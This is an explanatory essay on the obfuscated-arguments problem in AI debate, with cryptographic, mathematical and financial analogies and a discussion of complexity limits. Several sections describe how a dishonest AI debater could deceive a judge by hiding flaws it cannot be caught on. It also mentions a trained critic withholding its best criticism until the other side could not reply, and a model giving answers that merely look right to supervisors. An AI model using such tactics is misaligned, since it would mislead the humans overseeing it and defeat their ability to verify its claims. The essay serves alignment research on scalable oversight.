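Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat a real debate, because it looks suspicious. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test is much easier than finding a factor of an enormous number. Barnes told Filan that the proof isn't going to be that long. If the judge is convinced, the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence about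 the intervals. The rules could then ban arguments that rest on a search nobody can carry out. The physics arguments are harder to spot because they consist of many confusing claims about forces and energy, and no step requires an obviously hopeless search. Barnes and Christiano expected real obfuscated arguments to look more like these.

### Many flaws, too thinly spread

An argument can also contain an astronomical number of flaws without anyone being able to find one, as hash functions illustrate. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which programs use as a fingerprint of the input. Two different inputs with the same fingerprint form a collision. *Hash Functions*, a chapter from a cryptography course, points out that collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. A hash function is collision-resistant if no program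 can find a collision in a feasible time.

Suppose a collision-resistant function turns 512-bit inputs into 256-bit outputs, and the dishonest debater claims that it has no collisions. The debater divides the pairs of inputs into two groups, claims that neither contains a collision, and divides again whichever group the honest debater challenges. There are about $2^{1023}$ pairs, and about $2^{767}$ of them collide even if the function spreads its inputs as evenly as possible over the outputs.

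For roughly the first 767 rounds, the honest debater can attack either group, because both are so large that they almost certainly contain collisions. After that, the group under discussion is down to about $2^{256}$ pairs and contains perhaps one collision. The honest debater has to guess at each of the remaining 256 divisions, so its chance of ending on a collision is about 1 in $2^{256}$, the proportion of all pairs that collide. The debater's success depends mainly on how likely a randomly chosen step is to be flawed, rather than on the number of flaws.

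The honest debater could look for a collision before the debate begins. Unless the function has a weakness, this means hashing about $2^{128}$ inputs to find a repeated output. At a billion billion hashes per second, that would take around ten trillion years.

The assumption here is collision resistance, which is usually defined to mean that no efficient program outputs a collision. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains why a fixed, public function such as SHA-512 can't meet this definition. Collisions in SHA-512 certainly exist, so a very short program that just prints one also exists, even though nobody knows how to write it. For a debate, it is enough to assume that neither debater knows a collision or can find one.

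This example has a more severe form of the primality argument's weakness. The honest debater can point out that $2^{512}$ inputs can't all have different outputs if there are only $2^{256}$ outputs, and any judge who understands basic counting would accept that.

### Flaws that the builder knows about

In the primality debate, the dishonest debater could have chosen the number by privately multiplying two large primes, then claimed that the product is prime. The honest debater would be just as stuck as before, but the dishonest one would know exactly which interval's claim was false. This planted flaw is not an obfuscated argument in the strict sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the problem in terms of a single false subclaim that neither debater can identify, so the opponent can do no better than guess.

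Cross-examination could help indirectly with planted flaws. Suppose the factor is in the seventh interval and the honest debater asks a saved copy of its opponent whether that interval contains a factor. The copy can say no every time, which leaves no inconsistency to show the judge. The hope is that two copies of one model will share their internal state, so the honest copy would know the factors too. It would then choose the seventh interval, then the right part of that interval, and so on until the judge had only one division to do.

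Cross-examination matters more when the lie depends on details too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a computation with $2^n$ steps, where the machine's full state at any moment is larger than the whole debate transcript. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the halfway state only vaguely. This does little harm at first. Exactly one halfway state follows from the known start and exactly one leads to the claimed end, so the honest debater can ask about a single bit on which the two differ and attack the half that the answer makes false. After two moves, though, the debate is about a shorter stretch whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. An enormous number of exact middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and an enormous number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater then can't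 find out which half to attack with any feasible number of ordinary questions. With cross-examination, it can ask saved copies of its opponent about particular bits of these states. If the answers are consistent, they amount to definite states, and at least one half must contain an illegal step. If they vary, the honest debater can show the judge a contradiction.

This works only if the honest debater can still find the illegal step after its opponent has committed itself, and the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power to do so. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater has already openly committed itself to every step by claiming that none of the intervals contains a factor. Its saved copies will all repeat this claim. Sharing its internal state doesn't help either, because that state doesn't contain the factor's location. Barnes's argument about the two water pipes was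 of this kind.

So a dishonest debater facing a copy of itself is better off not knowing where its mistake is, because its opponent may know anything it knows. This is a reason to expect training to favour the 50% recipe over planted flaws, but only if the copies share what they know. If the dishonest debater can keep a secret, a pair of primes chosen in private works just as well.

### Planting a question for the opponent

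*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the paper on doubly-efficient debate, suggests that the honest debater can also use planted answers to test an opponent that claims to know things it can't know. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the debate, about the intervals for the product. If the copy claims to know the answers, the honest debater may make the product the subject of the debate. It knows the factors, so it will win if the copy lied. If the copy says it doesn't know, the honest debater has to go back to the original argument and pick a step there.

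For the proposal to work, the honest debater must be able to produce questions to which it secretly knows the answer, and its opponent must be unable to tell them from the questions that come up in ordinary debates. If the primes come from a slightly different distribution, the copy may notice and admit that it doesn't know the answer, but still claim to know in the real debate.

The post's counterexample to the first requirement is a kind of puzzle used by some cryptocurrencies, in which the solver gets a random string and has to find a second string so that the hash of the two together has a prescribed form. Nobody knows how to create such a puzzle together with its solution, because that would be as hard as solving it. Planting a solution is easy if the puzzle is instead to find an input that gives a certain output, and the person setting the puzzle can choose that output. They can pick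 an input, compute its hash, and then ask for an input that produces that hash. Planting is hard for the claim that a hash function has no collisions, since the honest debater can't plant a collision in a function that somebody else has already fixed.

A reader also asked in the comments why the fresh copy wouldn't just say "I don't know". If the dishonest debater had built its own number from secret primes, a fresh copy would notice that it didn't know the factors of the new number, and could behave differently. So the test, which is aimed at flaws nobody can locate, fails against a dishonest debater who planted its flaw. The reply conceded that the test would need a way to show that the two problems are equally difficult, so that ignorance about one is evidence of ignorance about the other. It added that nobody on the team knew how to formalise this, and that they had a different protocol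 with better properties on the way.

Another commenter wondered whether the problem might be narrower than it looks. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over a great many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but there may be subjects where it is hard and the debaters can show that it is. One could test this by trying to build an obfuscated argument against a correct primality test and seeing what prevents it. The reply distinguished weak cases, which are common, from strong ones. If the task is to find the best flight or the best design, a debater can offer the best answer it has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can then find the better answer, so one can check for weak cases by giving the other side extra time and seeing whether the verdict changes. Factoring is a strong case because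 a little more time doesn't help the opponent, who makes no partial progress between having no idea where the factor is and having it. To rule out strong obfuscated arguments, someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with special structure that the honest debater can exploit.

It is unclear which of these groups the physics arguments belong to. Their builders looked for the flaws and couldn't find them, but a few more hours studying the tree might have revealed them.

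## Why a judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one

A judge who could recognise an obfuscated argument could reject it without anyone finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify these arguments, but every candidate also appeared in honest arguments.

### What the judge sees

Suppose a judge decides two debates. In one, an honest debater gives a long argument for a true conclusion. In the other, a dishonest debater gives an obfuscated argument for a false one.

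| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Debater defending it | Says a flaw is very unlikely | Says a flaw is very unlikely |
| Debater attacking it | Says there is a flaw but can't find it | Says there is a flaw but can't find it |
| Any step the judge checks | Always sound | Almost always sound |
| Conclusion | True | False |

The judge knows the first two rows, can sample the third, and has to work out the fourth. Whatever rule the judge follows, the judge will almost always give the same verdict in both debates. If the judge trusts arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. If the judge distrusts them, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by saying it contains a flaw somewhere. Training under the first rule teaches a model to write obfuscated arguments, and training under the second teaches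 it to make vague accusations.

In a single debate, both sides can claim that the other's argument is wrong without being able to say where. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater can't say which interval contains a factor, and the dishonest debater can claim to be equally unable to say which step of the primality proof is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano list the conditions under which an honest argument is open to this treatment:

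- A small number of flaws would be enough to make the argument fail.
- The argument is too large for anyone to find one of those flaws by searching at random.
- The opponent says that there are enough flaws to sink it, but that it can't tell where they are.
- The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there was one.

The last condition matters because an opponent's failure to find a flaw can be strong evidence that an argument is sound. The judge doesn't have to trust the opponent, since an opponent that could show a flaw would do so and win. Suppose the judge starts out 50% sure that an argument is sound, and the opponent would find a flaw 95% of the time if there were one. When the opponent finds nothing, the judge should become about 95% sure. If the opponent would find a flaw only 1% of the time, the judge should be only about 50.3% sure.

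The judge has to know how well the opponent can search this particular argument for flaws. The honest debater may be unable to help, because the opponent may in fact be unlikely to find a flaw, or because the honest debater may not know how likely that is. It may also know that the opponent would find one, but only from an intuition built up over many examples that it can't explain.

The RSA-2048 example doesn't meet this condition because the primality proof is short. A reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step, and with some help the judge probably could.

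### Judging an argument by its form

Obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, but honest arguments can be too, as the physics trees showed. This is expected, because an expert explaining something to a layperson has to spell out everything that the expert's own concepts let them skip. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that justifies that confidence and whose every step a layperson could check. A judge who rejected long arguments would therefore reject the right answer to many of the hard questions that debate is meant for.

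The judge cannot reliably identify an obfuscated argument by asking whether it is the debater's real reason for its belief, because an honest debater's argument often differs from its reasoning too. An argument that a number is prime because the debater divided the candidate factors into intervals and found no factor would fail this test, since nobody comes to believe that a number is prime that way. But an honest physicist might see from experience that a problem becomes simple if one looks at the energy, and in a debate the physicist has to justify that shortcut to the judge or do the calculation without it.

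Translating an argument into terms a person can follow also makes its flaws harder to find. A model's own concepts may let it answer a question quickly but be of little use for finding errors in an argument that doesn't use them. If this is true of every argument a person can follow, the model may miss errors in all of them. There may instead be arguments that a person can follow and the model can search well for errors, but the model would still have to convince the judge that it can search them well.

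According to one commenter's summary of the finding, an expert can build a flawed argument that an equally competent expert can't fault and that doesn't immediately look suspect. The reply agreed, but added that the argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge. An expert may well find it odd, but that doesn't help unless the expert can explain why.

Barnes told Filan that debates could also have monitors who look for anything fishy, and rules against particular kinds of argument, such as political rhetoric. She suggested these as a defence against debaters who manipulate the judge, but they are less useful against an obfuscated argument, which can read like an ordinary technical explanation.

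Training would also tend to make any stylistic test less reliable, because if judges treat some feature as a sign of honesty, dishonest debaters get rewarded for copying it. Something similar happens in human debate. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, a former champion debater describes competitors who misuse phrases like "structural reasons" and speak very fast because judges reward it.

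The post itself, by another former competitive debater, recommends borrowing rules from American policy debate. Speakers there present their arguments in opening speeches and may not introduce new ones in closing speeches. Opponents question each other after each opening speech, and the side that speaks first also speaks last. The rules address a different problem. In a recent research project, an AI critic learned to hold back its best criticism until its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no such criticism to hold back, so a ban on late arguments doesn't help it. Questioning doesn't help much either, because the opponent can truthfully say that it doesn't know where the flaw is.

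Another commenter, who works on AI debate, noted that human debaters must present their whole case in the opening speeches, while AI debate theory is largely about arguments too large for that. A reader had suggested something similar in 2020, with debaters quoting passages from each other's written cases. Barnes and Christiano's side replied that this works if the debaters can write out the whole argument. The 2026 post was written without knowledge of the 2020 work, as its author acknowledged in a note added after publication. Neither the post nor its comments offer a new way to recognise an obfuscated argument.

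### Checking steps at random

If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the judge can check steps at random. Barnes told Filan that, for a fully conjunctive argument, an opponent with no idea where to look does no better than a procedure that picks branches by chance. (It is less clear what the equivalent would be for arguments that offer alternative routes to a conclusion.)

The logic tree of depth 20 from the previous section has 1,048,576 leaves, one of them false. A judge who starts out undecided and finds 1,000 leaves sound should be only 50.02% confident in the argument. To reach 95%, the judge has to check about 993,000 different leaves, nearly the whole tree.

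Training doesn't need the judge to be right in every debate, so penalising a debater very heavily on the rare occasions when a random check catches it could work, but only if a check catches it at least once. If each debate ends at one random leaf, a model could defend arguments of this kind in 100,000 debates and still have a 91% chance of never being caught. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are small compared with the computation spent on training. If there is enough computation to check nearly every step, the debaters may as well write out their full arguments for a model that imitates a human checker.

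Random checks work much better when an argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a debater says that a product's average rating is 4.5 out of 5 and lists all million ratings. The judge only cares whether the average is above 4, so one misreported rating makes no difference. Since ratings run from 1 to 5, no entry can be off by more than 4 points, so at least 12.5% of the entries must be wrong for the true average to be 4 or less. Checking 23 random entries would turn up a wrong one about 95% of the time.

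Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that are small or robust enough for this. They suggest that researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what models have learned from data without verifying it in each debate.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

The commenter who summed up the finding also suggested letting the honest debater open a second debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater would probably have trouble explaining its suspicions. For example, a physicist may feel, simply from having solved many problems, that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean.

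Barnes described a hypothetical debate in which one debater says that arguments from energy work better than arguments from forces on a certain kind of physics problem, because they worked better on the examples it has seen. The other debater says the opposite. Normally, the first debater would state how well its approach did on each half of the training data, and the second would challenge one of those figures. But an efficient model won't have recorded how each approach did on each example. An honest opponent could be sure that the overall figure is wrong without knowing which half is wrong, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again, with the training data as the argument tree.

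Barnes saw some reason to expect models to do better here than people. Debate rewards a model for explaining its reasoning, while people may be bad at explaining their intuitions partly because they have rarely needed to. A model trained this way might keep track of reasons that a person would forget. Even so, she thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, and that debate would need to be combined with some other method.

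### Imitative generalisation

Barnes and Christiano had in mind a method called imitative generalisation, which Christiano (2020) had proposed in *Learning the prior* five months before their post. They assume there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate is meant to verify the first kind of knowledge, and imitative generalisation would cover the second.

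Barnes explained it to Filan with an example about dog breeds. Suppose the training photos all have correct labels, and all the huskies in them are standing on snow. A neural network may learn that a white background means "husky", and then mislabel a husky on grass. People who know what dogs are, but don't know the breeds, would find that rule absurd. Imitative generalisation uses their judgement as follows:

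1. A search procedure proposes instruction books for labelling the photos.
2. People label the training photos using each book, and the procedure records how well they do.
3. People also say how plausible each book seems in itself, before looking at any photos.
4. The procedure picks the book that does best on both counts together.
5. People use that book to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

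In *notes on learning the prior*, written for a research training programme in 2022, the score in step 4 for a book $Z$ is

$$\log P(Z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the book. The second adds up the log probability that people using the book give to the correct label $y_i$ for each training photo $x_i$. A book that says huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like fits the training photos about as well as one that says they stand on snow, so the first term decides between them. If people find the wolf book 1,000 times as plausible, it leads by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Ten photos on which people using the snow book gave the correct label twice as much probability would cancel that lead, so the data can still outweigh people's expectations.

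A shortcut can do more harm than mislabelling a dog. For example, a model may learn to give whatever answer will look right to its supervisors. If the training data contain human mistakes, this model fits the data better than an honest one because it reproduces the mistakes. People judging which rules are plausible might reject this rule if they could see it.

For debate, the result would be a single record of what the data show, which debaters could cite without going through the data each time. A debate could end in either a small step of reasoning or a claim from the record. In the physics case, the honest debater could look up when arguments from energy are more reliable than arguments from forces, and use that to show the judge why its opponent's argument is odd.

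Barnes told Filan that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. The hard part is finding a form for the book that people can understand and that a computer can search as easily as it trains a neural network. A book containing the instruction "do whatever this large neural network says" would score very well on the data, but people would still be relying on a network they don't understand. Writing out in plain text everything that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has learned would be far too inefficient, and people wouldn't understand the result. Barnes suggested that the book might instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this part detects pointy ears". People reading the notes would reject a husky detector that took its input only from a snow detector.

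*notes on learning the prior* finds a further difficulty in step 3. Using a huge book is not so hard, because a person labelling one photo needs only the passages about similar dogs, and a debate could pick those out. Rating the plausibility of the whole book is much harder, because a person can read only a small part of it at a time. This is close to the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid, since a few bad passages in a huge book are as hard to find as a few false leaves in a huge tree.

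According to the notes, Irving had also come to think that the book would probably be the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. In that case imitative generalisation may turn into microscope AI, Chris Olah's proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and have people use that knowledge without running the network. Commenting on the notes, Irving said he saw no way to communicate statistical knowledge to people without simplifying it. He thought safety would then depend either on the simplified version being close enough to what the model has learned, or on somehow restricting the model to act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

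*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes imitative generalisation among several research directions and has a section on inferences that have no short justification. It describes the method as one way to shape how a model generalises when better human feedback may not be enough. Another is unsupervised learning, which here means looking for what a model knows without relying on human labels, but researchers have no guarantee that the pattern they find is the one they were looking for.

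## Human precedents for arguments too complex to refute

People struggled to refute complicated arguments long before anyone proposed AI debate. Sometimes nobody suspected a flaw, and sometimes one person knew exactly where it was and kept quiet. The case closest to an obfuscated argument is a theorem from 1991, which a critic could prove false without being able to say which step of the original proof had failed.

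### A false theorem with no known error

Alexander Grothendieck proposed that homotopy types and ∞-groupoids carry the same information. A homotopy type is what remains of a space's shape when stretching and bending are ignored. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure made of points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. The mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed to prove Grothendieck's idea for strict ∞-groupoids, in which the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly.

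In 1998, Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that strict groupoids can't describe even the surface of a ball. Take two deformations $a$ and $b$ that both begin and end at a path that never leaves its starting point. One can do them in succession, $a \circ b$, or side by side, $a \cdot b$. Let $e$ be the deformation that changes nothing. A strict groupoid always satisfies $(a \cdot b) \circ (c \cdot d) = (a \circ c) \cdot (b \circ d)$, so

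$$a \circ b = (a \cdot e) \circ (e \cdot b) = (a \circ e) \cdot (e \circ b) = a \cdot b,$$

$$a \circ b = (e \cdot a) \circ (b \cdot e) = (e \circ b) \cdot (a \circ e) = b \cdot a.$$

The order of $a$ and $b therefore makes no difference at all. On the surface of a ball, swapping them takes a further deformation, which carries information about the shape that a strict groupoid cannot represent. Mathematicians already knew about this effect. Simpson wrote the proof to cover any reasonable way of turning groupoids into spaces, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky used.

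This refuted their conclusion without addressing any step of their proof. Simpson wrote that if two of the 1991 paper's propositions are true, its main result is false. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that one paper or the other must contain an error.

In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), the slides for a lecture, Voevodsky recalls that he and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper. He gives two reasons why the error went unrecognized for so long. Simpson couldn't show where the mistake was, so it might have been in his counterexample. And although other mathematicians stopped using the result, nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, because both had strong reputations by then.

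The first half of the proof matched homotopy types with diagrammatic sets, an intermediate kind of object, and the second half matched diagrammatic sets with strict ∞-groupoids. Together the two halves would imply the theorem, which is false, so at least one half was wrong. A dishonest debater using the 50% recipe would split a false claim in much the same way. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that it was still unclear where the mistake was. He suspected the proof of Lemma 3.4, in the second half, which seemed to assume that gluing together two diagrams of a certain type always gives another of that type. Gluing can create a loop, which the type forbids.

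Twenty-two years after Simpson's paper, Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, settled the matter by proving a version of the first half and giving a counterexample to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. The sentence begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations". Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic (2025), in *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories*, call Simpson's refutation conclusive and say that Henry and Hadzihasanovic had each found specific mistakes.

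As in an obfuscated argument, a capable critic knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the bad step. The paper covered a notoriously intricate subject in only 18 pages and left out a great deal of detail. Hadzihasanovic gives this as the reason Simpson couldn't point to the error. In a debate, the 18 pages would be the top of a much larger argument tree.

This case differs from an obfuscated argument in debate in important ways. Kapranov and Voevodsky believed their theorem, and nobody had designed the proof to resist inspection. Years of work on the right tools also exposed the flaw, whereas a little more effort wouldn't help anyone factor RSA-2048. According to Henry, mathematicians largely accepted by 2017 that Simpson was right, before anyone had found the faulty sentence. They could do this because Simpson's proof was short enough for experts to check in full, but the judge of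 a recursive debate usually couldn't read either side's whole argument.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw.

Kempe's hard case is an uncoloured country whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Suppose that, going round the country, they are blue, red, green, yellow and red. To free up red, Kempe swapped red and yellow throughout the connected patch of red and yellow countries containing the first red neighbour. He then swapped red and green in the same way, starting from the other red neighbour. Either swap alone leaves a valid colouring. But a yellow country in the first patch may border a green country in the second, and after both swaps the two are red.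 Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

It took 11 years for someone to come up with the map that exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof, but a reader can check it in a few minutes. Debate relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Nobody in the 1880s had much reason to look for a flaw in the proof. A debate always includes someone who wins by finding a mistake, and such an opponent might have found Kempe's sooner.

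Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem differs from an obfuscated argument in that its conclusion was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Heawood's map exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof, but a judge who took it as evidence that some maps need five colours would have been wrong.

Voevodsky describes a similar error in his own later work. He wrote a paper on motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry, in 1992–93, and several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and built on it. He discovered that a key lemma was false only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough, and he published the corrected argument in 2006. He blames the fact that a technical argument by a trusted author that looks like arguments known to be correct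 "is hardly ever checked in detail". Those readers had no competing answer to make them suspicious, while in a debate at least one side says that something is wrong, but they were experts and had years to find the error. A layperson with a few minutes is likely to rely on resemblance even more, and the physics arguments from the OpenAI experiments resembled honest ones.

### A seller who knows where the flaw is

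Suppose a seller multiplies two large secret primes and writes the product into a financial contract, which pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the primes. The seller knows roughly what the contract is worth, but no bank can work it out. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses this example, then shows that sellers can do something similar with products much like those banks sold before the 2007–09 financial crisis.

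In the basic model, a seller holds loans of many classes, for instance mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. A loan in a good class has a 50% chance of paying out. Some classes are lemons, whose loans never pay out. Buyers know roughly how many lemons to expect, but only the seller knows which classes they are. The seller divides the loans into pools and sells one product per pool, which pays a fixed sum unless far more than half of the pool's loans default. If the seller fills the pools at random, the lemons are spread so thinly that the products are worth almost as much as they would be without any lemons.

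A dishonest seller instead picks some of the products and puts extra lemons into their pools. The seller gains most by adding about the square root of the pool's size, or about ten lemons in a pool of 100. Suppose a product pays unless more than 60 of its 100 loans default. If all the loans are good and default independently, the product fails to pay about 1.8% of the time. With 90 good loans and ten lemons, it fails to pay about 12% of the time. The other products become slightly safer than buyers expect, but the whole collection is worth less.

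The pools are public, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could catch the seller by checking whether any possible set of lemon classes turns up too often in some group of products. Random filling almost never produces such a pattern. But with 1,000 classes, 100 of them lemons, there are more than $10^{139}$ sets to check.

Real buyers need a shortcut for detecting the tampering, and Arora and colleagues show that finding one would mean solving the hidden dense subgraph problem. Here, the network has a dot for every class and every product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. The tampering leaves a small group of dots with unusually many lines between them. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no feasible method can tell such a network from a random one if the group isn't too dense. The result depends on that assumption, much as the prime-factor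 argument depends on the difficulty of factoring.

The seller planted this flaw, like a dishonest debater who multiplied the primes itself. If two debaters shared their knowledge, both would know which classes were lemons, and the honest one could point to the overloaded pools. But buyers can't see what the seller knows. In some versions of the model, they can't prove that anyone tampered with the pools even after the products have failed, when detection is easier.

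The possibility of tampering also hurts honest sellers. A car dealer can offer a warranty to show that a car isn't a lemon, but there seems to be no simple way to prove that a collection of pools is free of tampering. Buyers who know about the trick will therefore pay less for every collection, including the honest ones. In the model, the products can even make buyers worse off than if the seller had sold them the loans. A judge who distrusts all long arguments treats honest debaters the way these buyers treat honest sellers.

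None of this shows that any bank did it. Arora and colleagues say that this may be hard to test empirically because there is no public record of a firm's derivative trades. They also design derivatives that resist tampering, at least in their simple setting.

### More errors than there is time to answer

The Gish gallop is the best-known way to overwhelm an opponent with complexity, and the least like an obfuscated argument. Eugenie Scott named it in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994) after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists in public. The National Center for Science Education, which she used to direct, reports that she described the tactic in 2023 as putting out so much information, accurate or not, that the opponent can't refute it in the time available. Scientific American (2024) applied the term to Donald Trump's performance in the June 2024 presidential debate.

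Suppose a speaker makes 30 false claims in five minutes, and each takes a minute to answer. The opponent needs half an hour to answer them all. But the opponent can say what is wrong with every claim, so a longer debate or a written reply would solve the problem.

Recursive debate handles the Gish gallop fairly well because the debaters examine one claim closely and ignore the others. It needs a rule to stop the speaker from dismissing a refuted claim and relying on the rest, such as the early OpenAI rule that a single lie could lose the debate.

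### Who pays for the checking

Scott's own answer was that scientists should mostly stay out of these debates. An institution that has to reach a decision can't do that, but it can put the burden of checking a claim on the person who wants it accepted. For example, Arora and colleagues mention that critics of derivatives wanted an approval process like the one for drugs. Prover-estimator debate applies a related idea to AI debaters.

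Until 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In effect, the FDA had to find the problem. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application for thalidomide. She judged the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Nobody at the FDA knew that the drug caused severe birth defects, but she could delay it without knowing that. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress changed the law so that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show in controlled trials that it works.

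For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials. At the conventional standard of significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. But requiring two successes also screens out more drugs that work. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit, 19% of effective drugs will fail at least one trial, and if the chance is 80%, 36% will. A very rare disease may never have enough patients for a large trial, however well the drug works.

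Criminal courts also put the burden on one side, although there the default protects the accused. If the prosecution's case leaves a reasonable doubt, the defence doesn't have to find out who committed the crime. Some guilty people go free as a result.

The FDA can ignore a company's long argument about how its drug works because a trial tests the conclusion directly. An AI developer could also test many claims directly instead of judging the arguments for them, but debate is mainly for claims that nobody can test quickly, such as those about the merits of a transit plan.

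Mathematicians can't settle a general theorem by experiment either, and Voevodsky's solution was to have a computer check the proof. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Around 2000, Voevodsky looked for a practical one and couldn't find any. By 2014 he was doing his mathematics with one and no longer worried all the time about mistakes. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, he thought a mathematician's work was 5% creative insight and 95% checking one's own results.

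A proof assistant would have rejected Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 proof at the sentence about elementary transformations, without anyone needing a counterexample, because they didn't supply the sequence they said existed. It would also have rejected the first half of the proof until someone filled in the details, although a version of that half was right. Kempe's theorem, though true, would not have been accepted until 1976.

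Repairing a proof can take years even when the gap looks small. Voevodsky gives the example of a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, which had a mistake in one paragraph of a proof. The new proof replaced that paragraph with 30 pages. It didn't become public until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it. Meanwhile, almost all of the paper's claims had no valid proof.

Formal checking also needs a claim stated precisely enough for a program to check. "Four colours are enough for any map" can be stated that precisely, but "this contract protects the buyer" and "this transit plan is good for the city" can't, so a person would still have to judge some of the steps in arguments for them.

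## What can be verified when the debaters have limited computing power

Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only for questions in MA. These are roughly the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly.

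### From NEXP down to MA

Debate with cross-examination can decide problems in NEXP because it holds a debater to an argument too long to write down. Suppose a short program describes an enormous list of constraints on $2^{300}$ yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies them all. Alice says that one does. Her setting has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so she can't write it out. But Bob can cross-examine her about particular variables, and she can stay consistent only by answering from one fixed setting. If no setting satisfies every constraint, hers violates at least one, and Bob shows the judge that constraint and her values for the few variables in it.

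Bob first has to find the constraint, which may mean searching through something like $2^{300}$ constraints. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that a trained model would have "clever representations" that let it quickly solve problems whose human-readable solutions are exponentially long. The model could then unpack only the parts the judge wanted to check.

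Limits on computing power remove this advantage, because whoever can run the debaters can replace the debate with a single checker. Suppose Bob's honest strategy is a known polynomial-time program, and Alice's is too once she has whatever special knowledge she needs. The checker asks Alice for her strategy as a program, runs it against its own copy of Bob, and applies the judge's rule. Alice can send a program that beats Bob if and only if the true answer is yes. The checker runs in polynomial time, may flip coins, and needs one short message from Alice, so the question is in the complexity class MA.

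The checker in this argument uses as much computing power as the debaters, which is far more than a human judge has. Debate may therefore still save the judge a lot of reading, but it can't verify an argument that is too long for the debaters to go through themselves. This means that debaters who write out their cases in full, as a reader had suggested, can settle only problems in MA, not all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano's side nevertheless expected debate to work much like this in practice.

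Complexity theorists expect MA to be smaller than PSPACE, though no one has proved it. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the difference may seem academic, but they attribute serious problems in the human experiments to it.

### Human judgement as a black box

MA is a poor guide to how much computation is needed in practice, because it treats a proof of a thousand steps and one of a trillion steps as equally feasible. The model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tracks these lengths. It represents human judgement as an oracle, $H$, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. The model does not depend on how the person arrives at the answer.

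Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI must find the studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. $H$ decides whether a flaw is clear. The AI can predict what an expert would say about each study, but checking every prediction would take about as much work as having experts do the review.

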